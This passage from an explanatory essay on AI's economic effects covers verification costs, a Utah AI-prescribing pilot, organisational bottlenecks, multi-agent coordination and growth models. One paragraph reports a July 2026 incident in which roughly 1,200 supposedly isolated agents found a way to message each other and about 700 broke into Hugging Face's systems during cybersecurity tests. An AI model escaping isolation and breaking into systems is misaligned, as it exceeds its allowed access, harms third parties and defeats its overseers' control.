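A person can check the illustration at a glance, but checking the summary or the advice takes longer than doing the work, because the expert has to read all the same material and then compare the output with it. The firm can risk using an unchecked summary, but it leaves the contract advice to a person because checking is slow and mistakes are expensive.

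Better AI can loosen this limit. If the error rate fell to 1%, unchecked contract advice would take up 50 minutes, and the firm would give that task to AI too. But the firm would have to know the error rate on its own contracts, and users usually can't tell where AI is reliable.

The choice also depends on who bears the loss. If the client bears nine-tenths of it, the firm loses only 25 minutes by sending unchecked advice, so it has a reason to do so. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone", and they expect competition to push firms into it. People would still decide what the AI should do, check what they can and take responsibility for the outcome.

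As evidence, Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. But tasks that are easy to check are often easier to train AI on, so these products may have succeeded early because AI was better at those tasks.

A second AI system could do the checking, but it may share the first one's blind spots. If AI makes errors in 5% of cases and an independent checker catches 90% of them, 0.5% of cases still contain an error. If the checker can't detect half of the errors and catches 90% of the rest, that rises to 2.75%. A checker may also overlook some qualities of the work. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports that in Mollick's projects with Claude Fable 5.2, critics, fact-checkers and judges, presumably AI agents, found errors and proposed fixes,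 but he had to decide for himself whether the work was too long, repetitive or dull.

Human checkers could become scarcer as well. People learn to judge contracts by drafting many simple ones, so a firm that gives all the simple ones to AI may have few experts in ten years. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

### Waiting and permission

A clinical trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years, however quickly AI designed the drug. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials. If AI did all the other work instantly, the drug would still take six years. AI could save more by choosing better drugs to test. If one candidate in ten succeeds, a company has to test ten on average for each approved drug, but only five if AI doubles the success rate.

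The economist Ben Jones and his co-authors have estimated how much research output could rise if AI did all the non-physical work. According to EconoTimes, their estimates are up to 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. If physical work took as long as before and everything else took no time, these gains would imply that physical work makes up about 7% of research time in computer science and statistics, and 25–33% in chemistry and biology.

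A lack of permission can limit the use of AI even where no physical constraint does. In October 2026, Utah allowed AI from the company Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to new patients, at prices starting from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

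Suppose each review takes three minutes, so a doctor can approve 20 prescriptions an hour. While doctors review every prescription, the company needs more of them as it gains patients. Once they review only a weekly sample of 20, the work takes one hour a week whether the company has 100 patients or 10,000. The service becomes much cheaper to expand, although the AI has not improved.

The stages also show why permission takes time. If doctors find no serious mistake in 500 cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 0.6%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 cases without a serious mistake. A regulator might accept 500 cases for acne creams but not for drugs that can kill.

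The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla Health permission to offer only the services in its proposal. The permission lasts 12 months and is not an endorsement. Changing the proposal requires written consent from everyone who signed the agreement, so if the AI learned to treat eczema next month, the company would need their consent before offering that treatment. Nolla Health also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs, which gives it a reason to check them.

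Utah grants such permissions separately for each type of use. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new pilots, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans.

### Work inside an organisation

After a merger, someone in human resources may have to work out each employee's official service date. The calculation can be simple, but the information may be spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees. Some of it may be confidential, and the sources may disagree. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, call this organisational difficulty, as opposed to the technical difficulty of the task. In another of their examples, a nurse can't give a routine dose until a physician has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it, and a robot that gave the dose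 perfectly would have to wait just as long.

Barres and colleagues list six sources of organisational difficulty: dependence on other tasks, scattered information, limits on who may decide, timing, conflicting interests and conditions that change during the work. They had Claude Opus 5.5 search the papers behind 522 prominent AI benchmarks for these features. Only 118, or 23%, included any of the six, and about half of those included just one. Only four benchmarks required knowledge held by co-workers.

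GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the two tests of paid work described earlier, include none of the six. In both, the AI receives the materials at the start and works alone. A high score on either is therefore a poor guide to how well an AI system would do in a job where it has to find the right person to ask.

Most benchmarks don't test organisational work, so their omission of it isn't evidence that AI does it badly. τ²-bench, a customer-service test, does cover it, and success fell substantially when the AI had to guide a user through the steps instead of acting alone. Coverage is improving, from one of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 in 2026. Barres and one of his co-authors work for Mercor, a company that produces AI evaluations, so they have some interest in demand for new ones.

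Faster AI could make work even harder to organise. If an analyst's drafts take minutes instead of days, her manager has more to approve, and colleagues who rely on her figures have to adjust their work more often.

### Agents that work together

A firm could avoid some of these delays by using AI agents for a whole team's work, but the agents would then have to coordinate with one another. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem that distinguishes skill at individual tasks (competence) from how well people or AI agents work together (coordination).

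In their main example, output requires coding and writing. A firm's competence *L* is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills at the two, so a weak skill pulls it down sharply. A coder with skills of 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with 1 and 9. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both, so its competence is 5. An AI system with skills of 3 and 3 would outperform each member alone but not the team.

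For a firm with *m* workers, human or AI, and average coordination *c*,

output per worker = *L* × e^[1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)] × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of coordinating, which keeps growing with size as long as *c* is below 1. Output per worker is highest when

*m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

Doubling competence doubles output but leaves the best size unchanged. Better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile, as these results for a competence of 5 show:

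| Coordination | Best firm size | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.90 | about 17 | 19.6 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |

When coordination exceeds 1, firms have no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative". They argue that people can't exceed it because attention is limited, knowledge gets lost when work changes hands, and employees have their own interests. Copies of one AI model might avoid these problems, since they can share their complete working notes and pursue the same goal. In a large enough market, a single AI firm would then supply almost everything.

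To see what happens to pay, Imas and colleagues imagine six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but help others work together. Anyone who stays out of work gets the equivalent of 0.25. As AI becomes more competent, pay changes as follows:

| AI's ability | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Matches the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
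| Beats every person at both tasks | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The best firm size stays at about seven throughout. In the first step, pay falls by 30% for the specialists and 46% for the coordinators, but all 14 keep their jobs. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. By the last row, coordinators earn more than specialists because they make large numbers of very capable AI copies more productive. If AI coordination then passes 1, coordinators lose that advantage, and some or all of them lose their jobs.

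Job losses can be gradual if people and AI work in the same firm, which replaces people little by little as AI improves. They can be sudden if people and AI work in separate firms, because AI firms can undercut human ones. In a version where people get 1 for staying out of work, the number of coders and writers with jobs drops from twelve to zero when AI coordination reaches about 0.85. That is well below the threshold of 1, so mass job losses wouldn't require giant firms. The drop is abrupt partly because all twelve specialists have the same alternative to working. Real workers' alternatives differ, so they would probably leave over a longer period.

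The effect of crossing the threshold of 1 may also be less abrupt than it sounds. With coordination at 1.05, increasing the number of AI copies from a thousand to a million raises output per copy by only about 41%. Imas and colleagues' proof that one firm takes over covers only a market that grows without limit, and they think regulation, limited capacity and competition among AI providers would probably prevent a takeover in practice.

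Current AI seems to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite measurements by Ord in which doubling the number of agents raised output by roughly 39–60%, though the measurements ignore the value of finishing sooner. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributes less than 10% of recent AI breakthroughs to agents working together.

An incident in July 2026 is harder to interpret. During cybersecurity tests, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Barres and colleagues treat this as evidence that agents can coordinate at scale. Imas and colleagues call it a breakdown, because the agents acted on false beliefs about their tests instead of doing their assigned work. Both views can be right, but an employer benefits only if agents coordinate on the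 job they were given.

Early data on firms partly fit the model. AI-native startups employ 25% fewer people than similar startups, as one would expect if AI were competent but poor at coordinating. The labour data fit the wage prediction less well. In studies that Imas and colleagues cite, junior employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 7.7–19%, while starting wages fell by 4.2%. These figures come from different studies, so they don't show whether employment or wages fell first.

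If the model is right, benchmarks of individual skill could miss the most important changes. Large gains in competence might leave an industry's structure unchanged, while a small gain in coordination could transform an industry near a tipping point.

### Do these limits keep change slow?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that limits outside the technology will set the pace of change. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both transformed society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) wrote that the pace of change will depend on "the speed of human and organizational change more than progress in capabilities". They contrast this with a belief they attribute to many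 AI chief executives, that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks.

AT&T took 90 years to replace its operators, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as perhaps does the continued demand for radiologists. But AI might do much of the work of reorganising a firm, whereas a telephone switch couldn't retrain staff or rewrite a directory. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI couldn't learn any human task, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people for recordings of their work and train AI on them.

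This reply is strong when the limit is work, such as finding information, managing a project or preparing evidence for a regulator. It is much weaker for a five-year trial, where most of the time is spent waiting for results, and for permission, which depends on what officials and the public will accept.

New firms can also avoid having to reorganise by building their work around AI from the start. They may then take customers from older firms that adapt slowly, as in the model where AI firms undercut human ones. But new firms still face outside rules. Nolla Health's service, which depends on an AI prescriber, needed Utah's permission.

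Slow change so far doesn't settle the dispute. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. Measuring the delay between AI becoming able to do a task and firms relying on it would be a more useful test. If that delay shrinks as AI improves, AI is probably helping to remove the limits, whereas an unchanged delay would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

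### Releasing unused ability

When AI improves faster than people can put it to use, unused ability builds up. Some writers call this a capability overhang. Removing an outside limit could then make AI much more useful without any change to the model.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson describes a similar case in programming. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he attributes the appeal of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, mainly to changes in Claude Code, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. He writes that these changes made it "suddenly dramatically more useful". This is one observer's judgement, and the software's effect is hard to separate from the new model's.

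Removing one limit increases the use of an AI only until it reaches the next limit. Suppose an AI prescriber could handle 10,000 patients a day, but doctors have time to approve only 160 and only 400 people want the service. If the state stopped requiring approval, the number of patients would rise from 160 to 400 a day, but most of the AI's capacity would remain unused.

How quickly economic value is released depends on how the limit is removed. A software update can reach every user in a day, and in principle a change in the law can too. But Utah's pilot loosens supervision in stages, for one company and one condition, so any gain will probably be small and gradual.

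Physical limits usually ease slowly too. If AI designs 50 promising drugs a year and hospitals can test only ten, the backlog will reach 120 drugs after three years. If hospitals doubled their capacity to 20 drugs a year, the backlog would still grow by 30 a year.

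## From single jobs to the whole economy

A national economy can have weak links too. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) suggested that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The paper builds on the economist William Baumol's idea of "cost disease". A string quartet still needs four players, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods, which keep getting cheaper to make.

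Charles Jones uses computers as an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, partly because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

### How easily one kind of work replaces another

Growth economists usually describe weak links with a constant-elasticity production function. For an economy with two equally important kinds of work, *X* and *Z*, it is

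output = [½*X*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½*Z*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If input *X* becomes 1% cheaper relative to input *Z*, firms use about σ% more *X* for each unit of *Z*.

Suppose *X* and *Z* both start at 1, so output is also 1. AI then multiplies *X* by a thousand and leaves *Z* unchanged:

| σ | Output |
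|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| Very large | 500 |

The three rules for combining tasks in a job are special cases of this formula. Output follows the minimum when σ is close to 0, a form of the multiplying rule when σ is 1, and the adding rule when σ is very large. Whenever σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that depends on *Z*. When σ is 0.5, for example, an infinite amount of *X* could only double output.

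A value below 1 also means work that gets cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending, because firms buy more of it but not enough to offset the lower price. This has happened with computers. Their share of business income in the United States rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to about 3%, even though computers are now widespread.

### What free software would add

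The same formula shows how much an economy gains when AI makes some of its tasks free. Let *s* be the share of total costs that goes on those tasks. In the production function, *s* is also the share of the sum inside the square brackets that comes from them. As their output grows without limit, their term shrinks to zero, because its exponent is negative when σ is below 1. A fraction 1 − *s* of the sum is left, so output is multiplied by

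(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

This assumes that the other tasks get no more workers or equipment than before. But free tasks no longer need the workers and equipment that used to do them. If all of these move to the remaining tasks, each remaining task has 1/(1 − *s*) times as many resources, and output rises by that factor again. The total gain is then

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third. The gains from making each of them free are:

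| Free tasks | σ | Nobody moves | Everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | Close to 0 | 0% | 2% |
| Software (2%) | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Software (2%) | 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| All computer work (33%) | Close to 0 | 0% | 50% |
| All computer work (33%) | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| All computer work (33%) | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |

Free software would make little difference in any of these cases. For computer work as a whole, whether people change occupations matters at least as much as σ. Accountants can't become electricians in a month, but many of them, or the young people who would have replaced them, could in ten years. A gain of 19% is therefore closer to a short-run estimate.

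Jones uses the version in which nobody moves. The final text of Jones's article puts computer work at half of all inputs and still finds a gain of only 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published it. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2. With the same σ, output would more than double if everybody moved.

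Jones has worked for Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. According to an author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the article, Anthropic approached him after he had finished writing it.

### How much past growth came from automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti build a full growth model on this production function. They assume that tasks are complements, with σ at 0.3, but that either a person or a machine can do any given task. Firms choose whichever is cheaper, so machines take over more tasks as they improve.

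In this model, automating a task adds nothing to growth in itself, because a firm switches when the machine and the person cost the same. Similarly, the retail analyst saved no time when she first handed her report to AI. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Suppose a task costs $10 either way on the day of the switch. If people get 0.5% better at it each year, machines get 4.1% better, and wages and rents stay the same, the task would cost $9.51 by hand and $6.69 by machine ten years later.

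Jones and Tonetti measure the effect on total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Their central equation is

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers people getting better at tasks and all other sources of productivity growth. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business since 1950, the baseline is estimated at −0.1% a year and the machines' lead at 3.6 percentage points. Giving the lead a weight of 0.35 puts productivity growth at about 1.2% a year (−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6), nearly all of it from machines getting better at tasks they had already taken over.

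They also estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, because the improvements would have applied only to a shrinking share of the economy's costs.

These results depend on how many tasks firms automated, which no official statistic records. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in different years. By its estimates, machines did about a third of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the estimate of the machines' lead falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the historical finding disappears. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the paper's "weak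 link".

### Which tasks machines take next

The accounting also needs an assumption about the order of automation. Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people keep, which means that firms first automate work that people do slowly and expensively.

They justify this with Moravec's paradox, which is weak support because nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. The assumption is still plausible because firms have more to gain from automating expensive work.

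If it is wrong, machines have contributed less than the accounts suggest. Suppose the newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average remaining task. This has the same effect in the equations as halving the automation rate, so the machines' lead again falls to about 0.1 points.

### Two growth scenarios

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti include the production of new ideas in their model. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. This feedback speeds up growth, but the tasks that still need people slow it down.

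The model has two scenarios that differ in speed. In one, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| March 2026 draft | AI continues the past | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Annual growth | 2% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
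| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

When the model predicts infinite income, it no longer describes a real economy. Only the path before that point is useful, and reaching that point takes decades even in the fast scenario.

Each scenario has three possible endings: machines eventually do everything, people always keep about 3% of tasks, or the human share keeps shrinking without reaching zero. In the slow scenario, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Whether some jobs, such as running a kindergarten class, are impossible to automate therefore makes almost no difference to growth during most current workers' lifetimes. In the fast scenario, it makes a decisive difference to growth before 2060. If people keep some essential tasks for good, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve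 at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

The paper's numbers have changed between versions. The January draft put output 19% above trend in 2060, compared with 13% in the March draft. Jones's May 2026 slides show faster growth than the March draft in both scenarios, reaching 13% a year in the fast one. The National Bureau of Economic Research released the newest version on 23 November.

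The long-run result is particularly sensitive. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in one number:

Φ ≈ [people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / initial growth rate

When Φ is below 1, each round of new ideas leads to a smaller one, and growth settles at a steady rate. When Φ is above 1, the rounds get bigger and growth explodes. Φ is about 2 in the fast scenario and 0.95 in the slow one. A Φ of 0.95 implies that growth will eventually settle at 19% a year, but 0.90 would imply only 9%. By the same formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise Φ in the slow scenario to about 1.3, so growth would eventually explode there too. The model is much more informative about the next few decades than about the distant future.

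History supports the slow scenario. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) gave one possible reason: new ideas keep getting harder to find, so each great invention may only have kept growth from slowing. AI could be the latest such invention. He still expects it to change the economy profoundly over 25 years.

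Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, take a position between the two scenarios. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly but consider economic growth of 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than growth above 10%.

### Objections to the model

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it captures what is new about AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Real companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back, as Hughes's inventors did. If they succeed, weak links should disappear faster than the model predicts. But they may not, since AT&T knew that manual telephone switching was its bottleneck and still took most of a century to remove it.

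Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, so AI that helps design better AI has no special role. AI might also change how research works, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier results, but the model's assumptions about research come from a period when AI could do very little of this.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, which a company could create by investing in computing. This would change less than it seems to, because the model's machines can already replace people completely at a task. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if companies could add them much faster than ordinary equipment.

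Finally, in the model, either a person or a machine does each task. If an electrician with an AI assistant rewires a house in half the time, AI has improved a weak link without automating it. This is probably the most practical of Coey's objections, since many people use AI this way.

The blog Bayesian Investor argues in a July 2026 post that the model's forecasts are far too slow. Its writer expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. At 30%, an economy doubles every two years and eight months. The writer sees little use in the historical data because they end between 2017 and 2023, before AI had much effect on the economy.

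The March draft's fast scenario partly addresses the complaint about past data by deliberately departing from the economy-wide trend. But it still assumes the future will resemble one industry's past, and general-purpose robots would have no real precedent in any industry.

The forecast of 30% growth depends mostly on robots. Bayesian Investor bases the forecast partly on METR's time horizons, expecting them to carry over to physical work. There is little evidence for this, since METR's tasks involve only software and research, and robots still fail at most household tasks.

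Jones and Tonetti use the same σ in both of their scenarios and change only how fast machines improve, yet growth reaches 2.5% by 2075 in one and nearly 10% by 2040 in the other. These results contradict Bayesian Investor's further claim that the model's slow growth comes almost entirely from σ and little from the pace of automation.

The blog is right that σ would no longer matter for human labour once people weren't the weak link. But it predicts that other limits, such as energy, would then hold back growth. How much an energy shortage did so would again depend on how easily other inputs could replace energy.

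Past data may be a better guide to σ than to the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ on estimates of how easily equipment replaces workers, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. In their model, these estimates are an upper limit on σ, because they include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. Better software does little to change a hospital's need for both nurses and electricity, so AI may not change σ quickly. Over decades, though, firms can redesign products and drop troublesome tasks, which makes substitution easier than it is from year to year.

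### How local jumps disappear in national figures

Growth in these models is smooth even when it accelerates. A single firm's gain can still be sudden because of a minimum standard of quality or the cost of setting up a new workflow. Firms make the change at different times, so their sudden gains add up to smooth growth across the economy.

In the chaining model, firms have different thresholds because their workflows differ. Suppose the thresholds of a thousand firms are spread evenly between AI success rates of 50% and 95%, and each firm's costs for one workflow drop by a quarter as soon as AI reaches its threshold. If AI's success rate rises by one percentage point a month, it reaches the thresholds of about 22 more firms each month. Average costs then fall by a little over half a percent of their original level each month for 45 months. The average declines steadily even though each firm's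 costs drop all at once.

The telephone network followed this pattern. Small cities switched to dialling in a single day, while the national share of dial telephones rose over decades.

Even if every firm crossed its threshold at once, the savings from most workflows would be too small to see in national figures. If one workflow accounts for 0.1% of the country's costs, making it a quarter cheaper saves 0.025% of those costs, equivalent to less than five days of growth at 2% a year.

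### When many firms wait for the same improvement

The jumps could happen together if many workflows had the same weak task. Memory is a plausible candidate, because keeping a company's accounts, looking after a long-standing customer and maintaining old software all require remembering what happened months ago.

Suppose none of the thousand firms can use AI in its workflow until AI has a better memory, while AI keeps improving at everything else by one point a month. After 27 months, AI has passed the thresholds of 600 firms, but they still can't benefit. If a new model then solves the memory problem, all 600 can cut their costs by a quarter, and average costs fall by 15% at once. The shared weakness delays 27 months of gains so that they arrive together, but it doesn't make the total gain any larger.

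The effect on the economy depends on how much work the weak task is holding back. If the affected workflows make up 2% of the country's costs, the saving is 0.3%, which would be hard to notice. If they make up a third, the saving is 5%, equal to two and a half years of normal growth.

AI makes this kind of coincidence more likely than earlier technologies did, because thousands of firms use the same few models and those models have similar weaknesses. A new release also reaches all of its users on the same day, whereas AT&T had to rebuild its exchanges one at a time.

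Two things would still spread the gain out. First, firms take different amounts of time to reorganise. If the 600 firms needed between zero and three years, evenly spread, the 15% would arrive at about 0.4% a month, slower than if the weakness had never existed. Second, memory may improve gradually, as models' learning from practice did during 2026. A firm that needs AI to remember only last week's work could start using it long before one that needs it to remember last year's.

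Harm can spread through the economy faster than benefits. Jones points out that AI must strengthen nearly every link to produce large gains, but can do serious damage by breaking only one. His example is a criminal using an AI with superhuman programming ability to attack the financial system. Firms' reliance on the same few models adds to this risk, because a flaw in one model would affect many firms on the same day.

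### What productivity statistics can detect

Official productivity figures for 2026 are weak evidence for which of these accounts is right, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, such as recessions and changes in which industries are hiring.

Suppose it normally varies around a 2% trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and that each year is independent of the last. An average over *n* years then has a standard error of 1.5/√*n*. For a rise in growth to stand out at twice the standard error, statisticians would need about this many years of data:

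| Effect of AI on annual growth | Added growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 2024 estimate for the next decade | Less than 0.1 points | More than 900 |
| Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, level reached by 2075 | 0.5 points | 36 |
| Aghion and Bunel's 2024 estimate for the next decade | 0.7 points | 18 |
| Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, at the start | 2.2 points | 2 |

Jones and Tonetti cite the first and third estimates. Treating all four as additions to productivity growth simplifies them, but they differ so widely that this matters little.

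A single year's figure is therefore weak evidence. With these assumptions, growth would reach 4% by chance about once in eleven years, so a reading that high in 2026 would not show that AI had transformed the economy. A reading of 2% would fit Acemoglu's estimate and the slow scenario equally well. Several consecutive years near 2% would count strongly against the fast scenario, which starts with growth of 4.2%, but they would not show whether AI was having a small effect or none.

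An economy's growth rate would not show whether individual firms were experiencing jumps, because a thousand sudden gains at different times can produce the same rate as a thousand gradual ones. Productivity could also stay flat while AI use rose sharply, because in Jones and Tonetti's model the gains come only after the switch.

The gains are also hard to measure when AI makes something almost free. If a firm used to pay $10,000 for a translation and now gets it for $10, spending falls by $9,990. Statisticians record this as cheaper output only if their price index captures the change. If it doesn't, the gain shows up only when the translators produce something else. Improvements in health may hardly appear in the statistics at all, although according to Conversable Economist they could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth.

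Figures for separate industries would be more useful, and the government already publishes productivity accounts for about 60 of them. If firms cross their thresholds at different times, productivity should pick up in one industry after another. If a shared weakness disappears, productivity should pick up within a short period in all the industries it had held back. A recovery from a recession can also lift many industries together, so researchers would need to compare industries that depend on the missing ability with similar ones that don't. If that ability is memory, they might compare accountancy firms, which follow the same clients for years, with translation agencies, where most jobs stand alone.

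## What this means for forecasts of AI's economic effects

Forecasters who agree on how fast AI is improving can still disagree about its economic effects. One reason is that some expect general progress to remove AI's weaknesses, while others expect a few weaknesses to limit AI's effect on whole occupations for years.

### Whether a rising average is enough

Tomas Pueyo argues, as Mollick reports in One Useful Thing, that human ability is mostly fixed while AI's is growing rapidly, so AI will overtake people even at the things it does worst. This argument holds only if people's abilities stay about where they are, which is a safe assumption for the next decade, and AI keeps improving at every skill a job requires, including its weakest.

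Mollick doubts the second premise. If memory stays hard to improve, for example, AI could be superhuman at many things without ever being able to do a whole human job. He adds that some limits, such as the time regulators take to approve drugs, do not depend on AI's abilities.

Suppose a job has ten tasks and people score 100 on each. AI scores 90 on nine of them, gaining 10 points a year, and 40 on the tenth. The job's future depends on how fast the tenth score rises, but the average score barely reflects this:

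| Yearly gain on the tenth task | AI's average passes 100 after | The tenth task passes 100 after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.5 years | 6 years |
| 2 points | 1.6 years | 30 years |
| None | 1.7 years | Never |

Researchers would need to track AI's weakest skills over several generations of models to settle the dispute. The results so far are mixed. AI went from almost total failure to near mastery on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles within months, as Pueyo would expect, but it made no visible progress between August and November 2026 at choosing the better of two research proposals. Its ability to learn from practice, which is close to Mollick's example of memory, improved modestly during the year.

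theahura thinks the whole debate comes down to whether AI can keep gaining abilities until it covers everything people can do. Even if it can, a forecast needs a date. Both six years and thirty years are compatible with AI eventually doing everything, and an employer would plan very differently for each.

### Extending trends

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a trend in benchmark scores or time horizons. Recent forecasts of this kind were mostly too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it did so in 2026.

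Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Weak tasks could explain why rapid AI progress has not yet had large economic effects, because they can hold back the value of progress elsewhere. But the same pattern would appear if firms needed a few more years to adopt what AI can already do.

Forecasters who use time horizons to predict economic effects have to decide how long a horizon is enough to automate a job. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any does.

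Choosing the wrong threshold may not change the forecast much. Raising it from one working year to three adds 1.6 doublings, which delays the forecast date by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, or eleven months if it doubles every seven. The error is much larger if the job depends on something the test doesn't measure, such as knowing whom to ask for information, because then no horizon on software tasks would be long enough.

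Lifland and colleagues now prefer to forecast by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.2 times as fast with AI one year and 1.4 times as fast the next, the gain has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, and the forecaster assumes it will keep doubling. A speedup measured over the whole job has the advantage of including time lost on tasks that AI does badly. But these figures come largely from people's own reports, which may be too optimistic. A new bottleneck could also stop the doubling.

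### Adding up exposure

*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calculates a country's AI exposure by weighting each occupation's exposure score by its share of employment. Of 141 countries, Luxembourg scores highest at 0.37 and Burundi lowest at 0.14. The scores predict AI use well. A country whose exposure is 0.10 higher has about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. Part of this relationship may reflect wealth, since richer countries have more office jobs and can more easily pay for AI.

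Exposure scores are much less informative about job losses, and Murugan and colleagues warn against using them to predict those losses. Suppose a country has 100 workers and AI can do half of all their tasks, so average exposure is 50%. If AI can do everything in 50 of the jobs and nothing in the others, 50 jobs are at risk. But if it can do half the tasks in every job, no employer can replace a worker completely. Gans and Goldfarb point out that such averages overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

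In January 2026, Anthropic published a more refined measure as part of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. "Effective AI coverage" estimates the share of a worker's day that Claude could handle successfully, weighting each task by how long it takes and how often Claude succeeds at it. Data entry workers score near the top, although people use Claude for only two of their nine tasks, because they spend most of the day on one of those two. Microbiologists score lower than their task count suggests because they spend much of their time on laboratory work. The measure corrects for unimportant tasks, but it is still a sum, so it can miss a bottleneck.

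### Anthropic's estimate with and without bottlenecks

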